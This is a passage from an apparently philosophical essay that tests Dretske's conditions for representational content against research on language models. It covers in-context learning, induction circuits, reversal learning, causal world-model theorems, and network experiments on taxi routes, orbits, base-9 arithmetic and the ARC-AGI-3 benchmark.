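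A network with fixed weights can therefore still change within one lifetime, as Dretske required. However, its fast learning covers only the kinds of change that the weights allow for. Our network with two scores can switch between light and tone as often as necessary, but it has no score for a smell. If food began to follow a smell, the network could not adapt any more than the original unit could.

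### How a prompt changes what a model does

Most language models are transformers, which use components called attention heads instead of a loop of this kind. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text, so the activations for the next word can depend on anything in the prompt. This makes in-context learning possible.

The best-understood mechanism is the induction circuit, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) connected with in-context learning in general. If B came after A earlier in the text, the circuit predicts B the next time A appears. Suppose a prompt contains "apple bird" and, much later, "apple" again. At "bird", one type of attention head records that the previous word was "apple". At the second "apple", another type looks for that record, finds it at "bird", and makes "bird" more probable as the next word.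 The circuit's rule is fixed in the weights, but what it copies depends on the prompt. A model acquires the rule during pretraining, and *What needs to go right for an induction head* (2024) notes that these heads appear at about the same time as a marked change in the loss.

When a prompt gives worked examples of a task, copying explains only part of what the model does. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traced how information flowed through a small model, Gemma-2 2B, in five such tasks. The model first built activations for each example, drawing on the earlier examples, and then combined these activations to identify the task.

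A language model with fixed weights can learn a version of the rat's task. *CheeseBench* (2026) turned classic rodent experiments into text games. In the operant chamber, where an animal learns which action brings a reward, the model Qwen2.5-VL-32B succeeded every time, about as well as rodents do. In a maze with several arms, where the animal has to remember which ones it has already visited, the best open-weight model succeeded in 10% of trials, compared with about 70% for rodents. The chamber result is less impressive than it sounds, because these models were trained on a lot of text about conditioning and may recognise the situation.

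In-context learning also makes the new-cue condition easier to meet. A user can tell a model that a ringing phone now means that a delivery has arrived, then that a barking dog means the same, and so on. The length of the prompt limits how many cues the model can use at once, and there is also a practical limit for a rat, but neither is restricted by design to a closed list of cues. The difference between being told about a cue and discovering it matters for the origin condition, but Dretske's argument about content requires only the capacity to keep adding cues.

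### A grid made of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations"), examined how a prompt changes a model's activations. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid and made a list by moving at random from each word to a neighbouring one. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, was given only this list and had to continue it with a neighbour of the last word. As the list grew, the activations for neighbouring words became more alike, until a two-dimensional plot of the activations resembled the grid. When the words were arranged in a ring instead, the plot resembled a ring.

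Park's team measured the fit with a quantity called Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the average activations for two words and the sum covers all neighbouring pairs. Two neighbours that are 3 units apart add 9 to the energy, and at 1 unit apart they add only 1. The energy reached its lowest point shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. Park's team inferred that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict.

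The days of the week already form a ring in the model's activations, in their usual order. When a prompt arranged them in a different ring, the usual ring still accounted for most of the variation between the words, and the new one appeared in other directions. With enough text in the prompt, the model nevertheless followed the new ring in its answers. A model with fixed weights can thus give a word a second, temporary role without removing the first.

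A grid in the activations is an indicator of the grid behind the prompt, but it might have no effect on the predictions. In ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026), Andy Arditi points out that the task doesn't require a map. Consecutive words are always neighbours, so copying whatever followed "apple" before will always give a correct answer. Arditi switched off different attention heads and measured the probability that the model gave to correct words:

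| Heads switched off | Probability of a correct word |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 chosen at random | about 0.85 |
| The top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| The top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Without the induction heads, the predictions were much worse even though the grid was still visible in the activations, so the grid alone was not enough for good performance.

Arditi suggests that the grid is a by-product of the heads that record the previous word. They mix some of that word's activations into the current ones, and the previous word is always a neighbour. Three words in a line are enough to show the effect. Give them the unrelated activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so that every pair is 1.41 apart. Then add to each word the average of its neighbours:

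- first word: (1, 1, 0)
- middle word: (0.5, 1, 0.5)
- last word: (0, 1, 1)

The middle word now lies halfway between the others, 0.71 from each, while the two ends are still 1.41 apart. The line has appeared without any attempt to represent it. Arditi acknowledges that this doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only after a long stretch of text, even though the heads are active from the start.

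Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry*, argue that copying alone doesn't explain the model's predictions. They mixed walks from a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words, and found both shapes in the activations at once, in separate directions, where they would have expected copying to produce a single blend. They also moved activations from a prompt based on one shape into a prompt based on the other. The model's predictions switched to the first shape, even for pairs of words that had never been neighbours in the second prompt. This result is weaker than it looks, because those pairs could have occurred in the prompt that supplied the activations, so the team may have transferred a prediction that the model had already copied. In a separate test, they added the average difference between grid and ring activations to a ring prompt, which moved the predictions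 about 45% of the way towards the grid. They conclude that copying and a sense of the overall structure work together, which is plausible, but the evidence for copying is stronger.

### From an inert map to one in use

A better test gives the model a task that copying can't solve. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) followed the walk with word pairs that illustrated a rule, such as "move two steps down", and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. The paired words never appear side by side in the walk. The open-weight models did poorly, reaching about 40% at best on the four-by-four grid. When the prompt spelled out each word's coordinates, some of the same models exceeded 75%, so learning the rule was not their main difficulty.

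Lepori and colleagues call a state "deployable" in a context if it helps cause the model's response there, and "inert" if it is present but has no such effect. The grid was mostly inert in the new task, so it did badly on the flexible-use condition. Even if it had helped predict the next word, the model couldn't use it for anything else. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason in writing before they answer, were among the stronger models in the study. Some of them could handle words arranged in a line, but their accuracy also collapsed on grids.

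Seven months later, in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found a way to make such maps more useful. They began the prompt with up to 32 solved problems, each with its own walk and its own arrangement of words, so copying an answer from an earlier problem wouldn't help. Performance improved in all nine models they tested, and it improved even when the earlier problems used grids of a different shape.

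The solved problems moved the map to a different part of the activation space, and the model then relied on it more, though the map became no more accurate. Matsutani's team tested this reliance by erasing the map and comparing the damage with that from erasing other activations of the same size. The extra damage from losing the map was greater when the prompt contained solved problems. The team notes that part of the improvement came from shortcuts, such as ruling out words that could not be the answer. Still, the result resembles recruitment, since an indicator that was already present then gained more control over the output. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that structure formed from a prompt plays a causal part in a model's inferences.

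### When the right answers are reversed

The grid stays the same throughout a prompt, but in the light-and-tone example a rule stops holding. Psychologists study this as reversal learning. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave people and language models four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq". For each word they had to choose left or right, and a correct choice earned $25 or $5. From time to time, without warning, every correct answer switched to the opposite side.

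After a switch, someone who learns about each word separately will make a mistake on all four words, while someone who realises that everything has been reversed needs to make only one. Zeng and Wang therefore looked at the first trial after the first mistake, which used a different word. They counted a session as showing inference if performance on these trials was reliably above chance.

In sessions that showed inference, the models' accuracy fell to almost zero at the switch and recovered to about 80% on the next trial, compared with more than 90% for people. But Zeng and Wang had selected these sessions by their results on that trial, so a high score was to be expected. The share of sessions that showed inference is more informative. It was 16.2% for the open-weight base models, above the roughly 5% expected by chance but far below the share for people. It was higher for larger models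 and for commercial ones such as GPT-5.1.

Zeng and Wang also trained the open-weight models on examples of the task with varying words and orders, and the share rose to 76.1%. The weights were fixed again during the test, so each reversal took place in the activations. As in meta-reinforcement learning, slow changes to the weights had made the models better at fast learning. In sessions that showed inference, the difference between the activations for the two hidden situations varied less from word to word. Training the activations directly to have this property, without practice at the task, raised the share to 43.2%.

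A model also needs to detect that something has changed. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three models choose repeatedly between two planets in search of gold. Both planets paid out a quarter of the time. At the least random setting, the models switched planets after only 3% to 9% of their losses, and most runs stayed with one planet almost throughout. The payouts never changed, so the experiment did not test reversal. But a model that almost never visits one planet would be slow to discover that it had become the better choice, just as a predator that always avoids striped insects cannot find out that they have become harmless.

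*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, on a repeated choice between two options. One option paid 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 trials. On average, Centaur moved only weakly towards the option that was now better, and in some runs it didn't move at all.

Card-sorting tests, in which the correct rule changes between colour, shape and number, have produced mixed results. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) and *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) both reached the favourable conclusions stated in their titles. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that models did not improve the longer a new rule had been in force, even though the instructions included a warning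 that the rule would change.

Some of this variation comes from what the prompt asks for. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave AI agents several groups of tools that did the same job, but only one group worked at a time. The working group changed without notice during a long session. When it changed to a group that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 completed the job in 87% of its turns and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 39%. GPT-5.5 usually did this by calling other groups as well as the right one.

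Ye measured the share of an agent's calls that went to the working group after each change, and multiplied these shares to score adaptation. An agent that always called one other group as well would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 after two changes, even if it completed every job. Ye then added an instruction to reuse whatever had worked last and to switch after a failure. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but the scores of two weaker models hardly changed. The instruction didn't change the weights, so the weights can't have been what kept the two stronger models' scores low without it. Whether a model with fixed weights meets the revision condition can therefore depend on its prompt, and a poor result with one prompt doesn't show that the model would fail the condition with another.

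### Can a state acquire a function in one conversation?

A rat's state acquires its function over many trials, but a conversation may last only a few minutes. Grindrod reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest a model can acquire functions concerning the world "on the fly" when a prompt contains worked examples, because the examples set a standard of correctness beyond predicting the next word.

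On a historical theory, a state has a function because of effects it has already had, so a prompt that sets a standard for correct answers doesn't seem to be enough to give a state a function. If a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and asks for the translation of a fourth, there is a right answer, but the model hasn't yet done anything in this conversation that could have succeeded or failed. The worked examples may explain why a state now controls the answer, but no earlier success of that state explains it.

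Feedback makes a better case for adaptation after the weights are fixed. If a model answers "left" to "baf", earns $25 and answers "left" again because of this, the earlier result has contributed to its present disposition. This appears to fit Shea's account of functions that come from learning. It is also closer than pretraining to how the rat learns, because the model receives the consequences of its own choices.

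The network with two scores shows how learning differs from merely responding to a longer input, which a critic could say is all the model does. The light's effect on the network's output depends on the light's score, which depends on how well the light has predicted food. What the light indicated therefore helps to explain why it does or doesn't control the output, which is the kind of explanation Dretske wanted. A thermostat also behaves differently when its input changes, because the room's temperature bends its strip, but no record of past temperatures alters what the bending does.

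Grindrod's objection to functions acquired in fine-tuning would apply even more strongly here. He finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should determine whether a model has meaningful states, when pretraining is what makes the model so capable. A few lines of conversation are more marginal still. His objection is a good reason not to credit a whole model with meaning because of one prompt, but it is less convincing for a single state. Learning to press a bar is also a marginal event in a rat's life and depends on abilities the rat already had.

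A harder problem is that a conversation's past can be invented. In the experiment by Wang, Ward and Zhang, the prompt was a list of earlier choices and their results. Anyone could spend a few minutes writing a list of trials that never took place, and the model would compute the same activations as if it had made those choices. On a historical theory, the state has a function after the real trials but not after the invented ones, just as the trained unit has a function and the hand-written one does not.

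It is also unclear what carries the function from one turn to the next. The rat's brain persists from trial to trial, and learning changes its connections. A language model's activations may be discarded after each answer and recomputed from the text of the conversation, so the text may be all that persists. One could reply that the function belongs to a type of state that the model produces again each time. If so, a conversation with real feedback can give a state a function, though only a narrow one that lasts as long as the conversation.

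### Systems that keep learning

Changes that outlast a conversation have to be stored somewhere, either in the weights or outside the network:

| Form of adaptation | What changes | What triggers the change | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Activations | New text in the prompt | Until the text is no longer in the prompt |
| Training for one task | Often a small set of added weights | A new task with a few examples | Until the system discards those weights |
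| Continued training | The network's own weights | New data and the errors on it | Until later training changes them again |
| External memory | Notes or records outside the network | A rule, or the model's decision to save something | Until someone or something edits or deletes them |

In 2025, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues published a well-known example of training for one task. Before their model attempted each puzzle, they trained a small set of extra weights on that puzzle's examples, then started afresh for the next. The same year, a Google team led by Ali Behrouz described Titans, a design with a memory module whose weights change as the network reads. Text that the module predicts badly causes a larger change, and older contents gradually fade. Like activations, the module adapts during a single input, but it stores what it learns in weights.

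Other systems make lasting changes. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues trained a language model to write its own study material about a new passage, then updated its weights on that material. Matsutani and colleagues point to a growing number of methods from 2026 in which an agent first uses its experience in the prompt and then trains on what it produced. This can turn a temporary change in activations into a lasting change in the weights.

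The usual problem with lasting changes is forgetting. After the two extra steps on the new pattern, our unit's loss on the old pattern, where food follows the light, has risen from 2.01 to 2.77, so it is no better at that pattern than before it learned anything. The revision condition requires this if the old pattern has gone for good, but it is a fault if food follows the light in one room and the tone in another, because the unit forgets each pattern as it learns the other. To keep both, it would need an input for the room and a way to make the roles of light and tone depend on that input. Zweiger's team had the same problem, as their model got worse at answering questions about earlier passages as it kept updating itself.

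A network can also become worse at learning. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on long series of tasks, such as telling apart one pair of image categories after another. With standard methods, the networks gradually lost the ability to learn new tasks, until they did no better than much simpler ones. One contributing cause is that many units output zero when the weighted sum of their inputs is negative, and training can leave such a unit with weights that make this sum negative for every input. Its output is then always zero, so small changes to those weights don't affect the loss, and gradient descent doesn't change them.

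Dohare's team prevented much of the decline by continually resetting a small number of little-used units to random values. Their results mean that ongoing training doesn't guarantee that a network meets the revision condition. A network that has lost its plasticity resembles a rat that learned to press a bar and can no longer unlearn it, despite further training.

External memory avoids both problems, because saving a note changes no weights. An agent that writes "the tone now predicts food" in a file can read the note weeks later, and another agent with access to the file can use it too. But the note affects behaviour only if the agent finds it, puts it in the prompt and acts on it, so using it relies on the same in-context abilities as using any other text. If food begins to follow the light again, the outdated note will also mislead the agent until something corrects it.

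*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) addresses a related failure in which agents repeat earlier errors from memory. Its remedy, called anti-persistence, keeps a log of the results of past tasks. For each new task, the system looks up the ten most similar entries and uses their results to choose how to proceed. A success counts as 1, or 0.95 if it needed an extra call to the model, and a failure without that call counts as 0. If these entries are not similar enough to the new task, the system uses whatever has worked best overall. A stored method that stops working can therefore lose its influence without any change to the model's weights.

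## Tests of networks under changed circumstances

A network can have the means to adapt and still adapt badly, because how well it copes with a change depends largely on what it learned beforehand. Some researchers have proved what any system must have learned if it copes with enough changes. Others have changed a trained network's task or surroundings and measured the effects.

### Regret and causal models

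Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that keeps making good decisions under a wide range of distribution shifts, which are differences between the conditions it learned in and those it now meets. They judge its decisions by their regret, which is how much less the agent earns on average than it would with the best possible policy:

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy].

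Here U is the payoff, E means the average, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Suppose a rat can press a bar or wait. Pressing earns 1 if the dispenser has food and loses 1 if it doesn't, and waiting earns 0. If the dispenser has food 20% of the time, pressing earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A rat that always presses therefore has a regret of 0.6, and one that always waits has a regret of 0.

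The shifts in the theorem are interventions, such as fixing a light on, reversing it, or doing one of these with a certain probability. The agent knows which intervention has taken place but gets no practice in the new conditions. Richens and Everitt prove that if its regret is at most δ after every intervention of this kind, an observer who knows the payoffs can work out an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. For any variable with value v and direct causes with values c, the recovered probabilities P′ satisfy

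|P′(v | c) − P(v | c)| ≤ γ(δ),

where P is the true probability. The error limit γ(δ) is 0 when the regret is 0, and it grows in proportion to δ when the regret is small. So the choices of a perfect agent reveal the exact causal model, while those of a slightly imperfect one may fail to reveal some weak causes. The reverse also holds, because an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

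Two assumptions limit the result. The best policy must depend on the environment, or the agent could learn one response and use it everywhere. The agent's choice also must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its payoff. This second assumption holds for labelling a photograph but not for most games. Richens and Everitt expected that it could be dropped, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that, judging by its title, reaches the same result "even under mediation", meaning when the agent's actions do change its surroundings.

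### Recovering a cause from a rat's choices

Suppose a light is on 75% of the time. The dispenser contains food 80% of the time when the light is on and 20% when it is off, or 65% overall. These figures fit two environments. In one, the light's switch also fills the dispenser. In the other, a sensor in the dispenser controls the light. If someone forces the light on, the chance of food will be 80% in the first environment but still 65% in the second.

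Now imagine a rat that can see neither the light nor the food but somehow knows what the experimenter has done. With probability q, the experimenter has forced the light on and left the dispenser alone. Otherwise, the experimenter has forced the light on and emptied the dispenser. If p is the chance of food when the light is forced on, pressing earns

q × (2p − 1) + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2pq − 1

on average. A rat with no regret will start pressing once q rises above 1/(2p). An observer who sees it start at 0.625 can infer that p is 80%, and one who sees it start at 0.77 can infer that p is 65%.

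The observer then repeats the procedure with the light forced off. In the first environment, the chance of food is only 20%, so the light affects the food. (Pressing wouldn't be worthwhile there even with the dispenser left alone, so the experimenter has to mix in a full dispenser instead of an empty one.) In the second environment, the chance is 65% again, so the light has no effect. The observer can therefore tell from the rat's choices which environment it is in, even though light and food occur together equally often in both.

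An observer can learn less about p from a less perfect rat. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, the rat in the first environment could start pressing anywhere between 0.56 and 0.69. Even an observer who saw it start at 0.625 could infer only that p is between 72% and 88%.

This theorem bears on the revision condition. In the second environment, the light is forced on and so loses its usual information about food, and a rat with no regret takes this into account at once. The theorem's requirement is much stronger than the revision condition, however, because it covers every possible intervention and allows no time for learning. A real rat that stops pressing only after twenty unrewarded presses still meets the revision condition. The theorem also doesn't bear on the origin condition, since the rat could have acquired its policy by learning, by evolution or from an engineer. The rat's weights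 don't need to change either, because it receives the information about the intervention as an input.

### Agents with many goals

A second theorem concerns new goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal with up to n steps, such as reaching one place, then another, then pressing a button. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The observer can then estimate the probability P that an action in one situation leads to another situation, with an error of at most

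√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

When P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for an agent that does as well as possible on goals of 51 steps. The same limit holds for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible on goals of 501 steps. So even an agent that usually fails must have learned a lot about its environment if it fails less often than chance would predict on very long tasks.

In the proof, the agent gets goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and its first move shows which one it has chosen. Suppose pressing a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent must choose between "the door opens at most k times in ten presses" and "the door opens more than k times". A perfect agent will choose "more than" when k is 2, because this has a 62% chance, and "at most" when k is 3, because this has a 65% chance. From these two choices, an observer can infer that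 the door opens between about 26% and 36% of the time. With 100 presses, the same method narrows the range to about one percentage point, so the observer learns more from longer goals.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate goals reveals nothing definite about these probabilities. It only needs to know which action is best for each goal, not how likely that action is to work.

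The method was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered probabilities still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents managed longer goals. The theorem also requires that the agent can observe the whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses agents that can't.

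These results bear on the flexible-use condition because the same agent has to act differently as its goals vary, with only its input changing. Richens and colleagues also note that adapting to a changed environment takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. To plan for any combination of light and food, an agent needs to know how likely each action is to produce that combination. It needs to know whether the light causes the food or the reverse only if someone interferes with one of them. In these strong forms, then, the revision condition is harder to meet than the flexible-use condition.

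### A model that no part of the agent stands for

The theorems don't show that adaptable agents must represent their surroundings, because a fact can be calculated from a system even if no part of the system has the function of indicating it. For example, if every bus travels at exactly 60 km/h, a reader can calculate the distance between any two stops from the times in a timetable, yet no number in the timetable has the function of giving a distance. Similarly, a reader can calculate the 80% chance of food from a table that consists of "wait if q is below 0.625" and "press if q is above 0.625", although neither entry has the function of indicating that chance.

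Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They write that their theorem proves the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. The theorems guarantee only that the information is somewhere in the agent's dispositions to act, not that any state has the function of indicating it.

A table soon becomes impractically large. With 20 situations, there are about ten trillion possible sequences of ten target situations, and a network that handled them all with a few million weights would almost certainly have to calculate its choices from something it could reuse. This is a good reason to look for internal states that stand for parts of the environment, but it isn't part of the proof, which requires the agent to succeed only at a set of goals small enough for a table to hold.

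### Taxi rides with forced detours

If a network does poorly after a change, the theorems imply that it may not have learned an accurate model. A well-known experiment by Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, seemed to find such a case. They trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride listed the origin, the destination and then the turns, such as north or south-west. The models never saw the map, which had 4,580 intersections. One model learned from the shortest routes between places and another from random walks through the streets.

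Both models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to explain why such measures can mislead. The board has 1,000 rows, and play continues until it is full. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks one of the seven columns at random will nearly always make a legal move, because columns are rarely full.

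They then forced the models to take detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a randomly chosen legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
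| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

When the team instead forced the turn that the model rated least likely, the second model's result at 75% fell to 51%. This model also did badly on a consistency test. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, but the model treated them differently in about half of cases. The map that the team drew to best fit its routes included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The team concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

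Detours test the flexible-use condition, because the model has to reach the same destination from places its own route would not have included. The weights stayed fixed, and the forced turns entered the context like any others, so any adaptation took place in the activations. The first model hardly adapted, and the second adapted well until detours became very frequent. The experiment didn't test the revision condition, because the streets never changed. To test it, the researchers would have had to close a street and check whether the model stopped using it.

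Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the model trained on random walks and found a highly accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the activations that the taxi was there. They also found a kind of compass that tracked the direction of the destination. When they edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, the model usually chose a turn that suited the new position.

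Beckmann and colleagues found that the model made illegal turns because it sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. The activation patterns for thousands of intersections overlap because they share a small part of the available space. Late in a ride, if the destination is still far away, the pattern for the taxi's real position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The model then chooses a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Such situations were very rare in training but common in the tests, because forced detours kept pushing the taxi away from its destination.

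These slips are often harmless. Intersections that allow the same turns have similar patterns, so the model may mistake one for another and still choose a legal turn. When the team kept strengthening the correct position throughout the ride, success in their hardest detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The gain is modest, so losing track of its position is probably not the model's only problem. A smaller model with the same kind of training reached 77.5% without this strengthening.

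The first team was wrong about this model's map but right that the model was unreliable. Their conclusion is better supported for the model trained on shortest routes, in which Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with the same accuracy. Training on shortest routes seems to expose a network to few of the side streets that a detour requires.

### From orbits to forces

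Another experiment changed what the network had to predict. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also accounts for many other motions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the force that explains them. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation.

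They then fine-tuned the network to give the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had been using forces to predict positions, it should have needed only a few examples to learn to report them. Instead, its answers were poor. The team used a program that searches for simple formulas to find the law that best fitted these answers, and it found a different law for each of five groups of solar systems. One of them was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't even mention distance. With the true masses, positions and velocities as inputs, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

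Vafa and colleagues got similar results for transformers trained on Othello. When different moves lead to the same board, a network that relies on the board should give the same answer to a new question about it. After fine-tuning on such questions, the trained transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 on this measure and an untrained one scored 0.71. Another type of network often reconstructed the board incorrectly but still got the set of legal moves right. They concluded that these networks had learned shortcuts suited to their original task. These results are compatible with the evidence that an Othello network uses its record of the board to predict moves, but they suggest that such a record may be of little use for anything else.

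The study tests the flexible-use condition in an unusual way, because the networks adapted through changes to their weights. It tests whether training can make a network use an existing state for a new purpose, rather than whether the network can already use that state for several purposes. A failure is therefore hard to interpret, since the network may have no state that tracks force, or it may have one that it didn't learn to use during fine-tuning.

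Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) traced the failure to details of the network's design. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so at first it had no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, its map of space was too rough to give the accurate distances it needed to calculate forces. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. They also added small random errors to the positions during training, so that the networks learned to recover from their own mistakes.

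The length of the input then determined what the networks learned. A planet's next position depends approximately on only its last two positions and the force on it:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

When a network received only two positions, a probe could recover the force from its activations with an R² of about 0.999. When a network received 100 positions, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but a probe could recover the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The two networks resembled Newton and Kepler, respectively. The 100-position network also predicted long stretches of the orbit more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors.

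This reply shows that a transformer can form an accurate indicator of force, so the 2025 result doesn't reflect a general limit on what such networks learn. But its evidence comes from probes and doesn't show that the network could use the force in a new task. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force-based network would work in conditions far outside its training. Suppose a passing star knocks a planet into a new orbit. Once the star has gone, the force-based network needs only two positions from the new orbit, while the other network's input still contains up to 100 positions from the old orbit, which don't fit the new one. If Liu and colleagues are right, this second network would be slower to meet the revision condition, even though it predicts ordinary orbits better.

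### Arithmetic in base 9

A tester can also keep the task and change a familiar rule. Most people who can add in base 10 can also add in base 9, given time, by carrying at nine instead of ten. For example, 58 + 14 = 73 in base 9, because 8 + 4 is one nine and three left over. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 but much less accurately in base 9. They took this as evidence that the model relied partly on procedures specific to the usual version of the task.

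Only sums with a carry can show whether a program is adding in base 9 or base 10. Without a carry, the digits of the answer are the same in both bases, as in 12 + 34 = 46. If a tester picks two-digit base-9 numbers at random, a program that ignores the instruction and adds in base 10 will still get about 24% of the answers right. Similarly, only levels with the coin away from the wall could show whether the CoinRun agent had learned to go to the coin or to the wall.

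This tests the revision condition, but the model doesn't have to discover the change because the prompt states the new rule. A model that succeeds has adapted through its context. GPT-4 adapted only partly, but it predates reasoning models, which write out long calculations before they answer, so its errors are not evidence about current models. More recent tests are harder in one respect, because the system has to discover the rules itself.

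### Finding out the rules by acting

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutumnBench, in which a person or a model first explores a small grid world without earning any reward. They then answer questions that can involve working out what is hidden, planning how to reach a certain arrangement or noticing that one of the world's rules has changed. The last kind directly tests the revision condition, and a model has to pass it using its context. People did better than the reasoning models of 2025, but much newer models have since mastered a similar test.

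ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of simple video games, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the actions do and how to win. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, and kept most of the games private so that nobody could train a model on them.

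A player has to be efficient as well as successful. The score for each completed level is

[min(1.15, h / a)]²,

where a is the number of actions the player took and h is a human baseline. A player that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and no game can contribute more than 100%.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten completed it. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among only those who finished it. So the foundation's report that humans can solve all the games doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%.

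The best scores rose from almost nothing to the maximum within nine months:

| Date in 2026 | System | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four models | No added software | 0.5% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's harness | 99.9% |
| December | Tufa Labs' winning competition entry | Software that can run offline | 72.56% |
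| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | An adapter from the provider | 100% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a game and manages the model's memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the 62.7% figure and explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports the higher figure, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the December results. The competition used a separate set of private games, so its winning score isn't strictly comparable with the others.

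Constantin's title credits the harness for Astra's higher score. Harnesses warrant some suspicion because their designers can build in their own solutions. The foundation described a harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Built-in solutions are a less convincing explanation for a nearly perfect score on games the designers have not seen. More probably, OpenAI's harness helped Astra keep and use what it discovered, as paper helps someone with a long calculation. A score then measures the model and its harness together, but Astra with only the standard harness still far outperformed any model in March.

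Testers can also mistake earlier training for adaptation. The foundation thinks this happened with its previous tests, which were puzzles with coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3 received a puzzle in which numbers stood for colours, but the prompt did not say which number meant which colour. The model's reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as the public puzzles do. It had evidently been trained on many of them, so some of its apparent adaptation may have come from that training. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately made its private games different from the public ones, so this is a less likely explanation of Astra's results. Training on many other games may still have made Astra better at exploring new ones.

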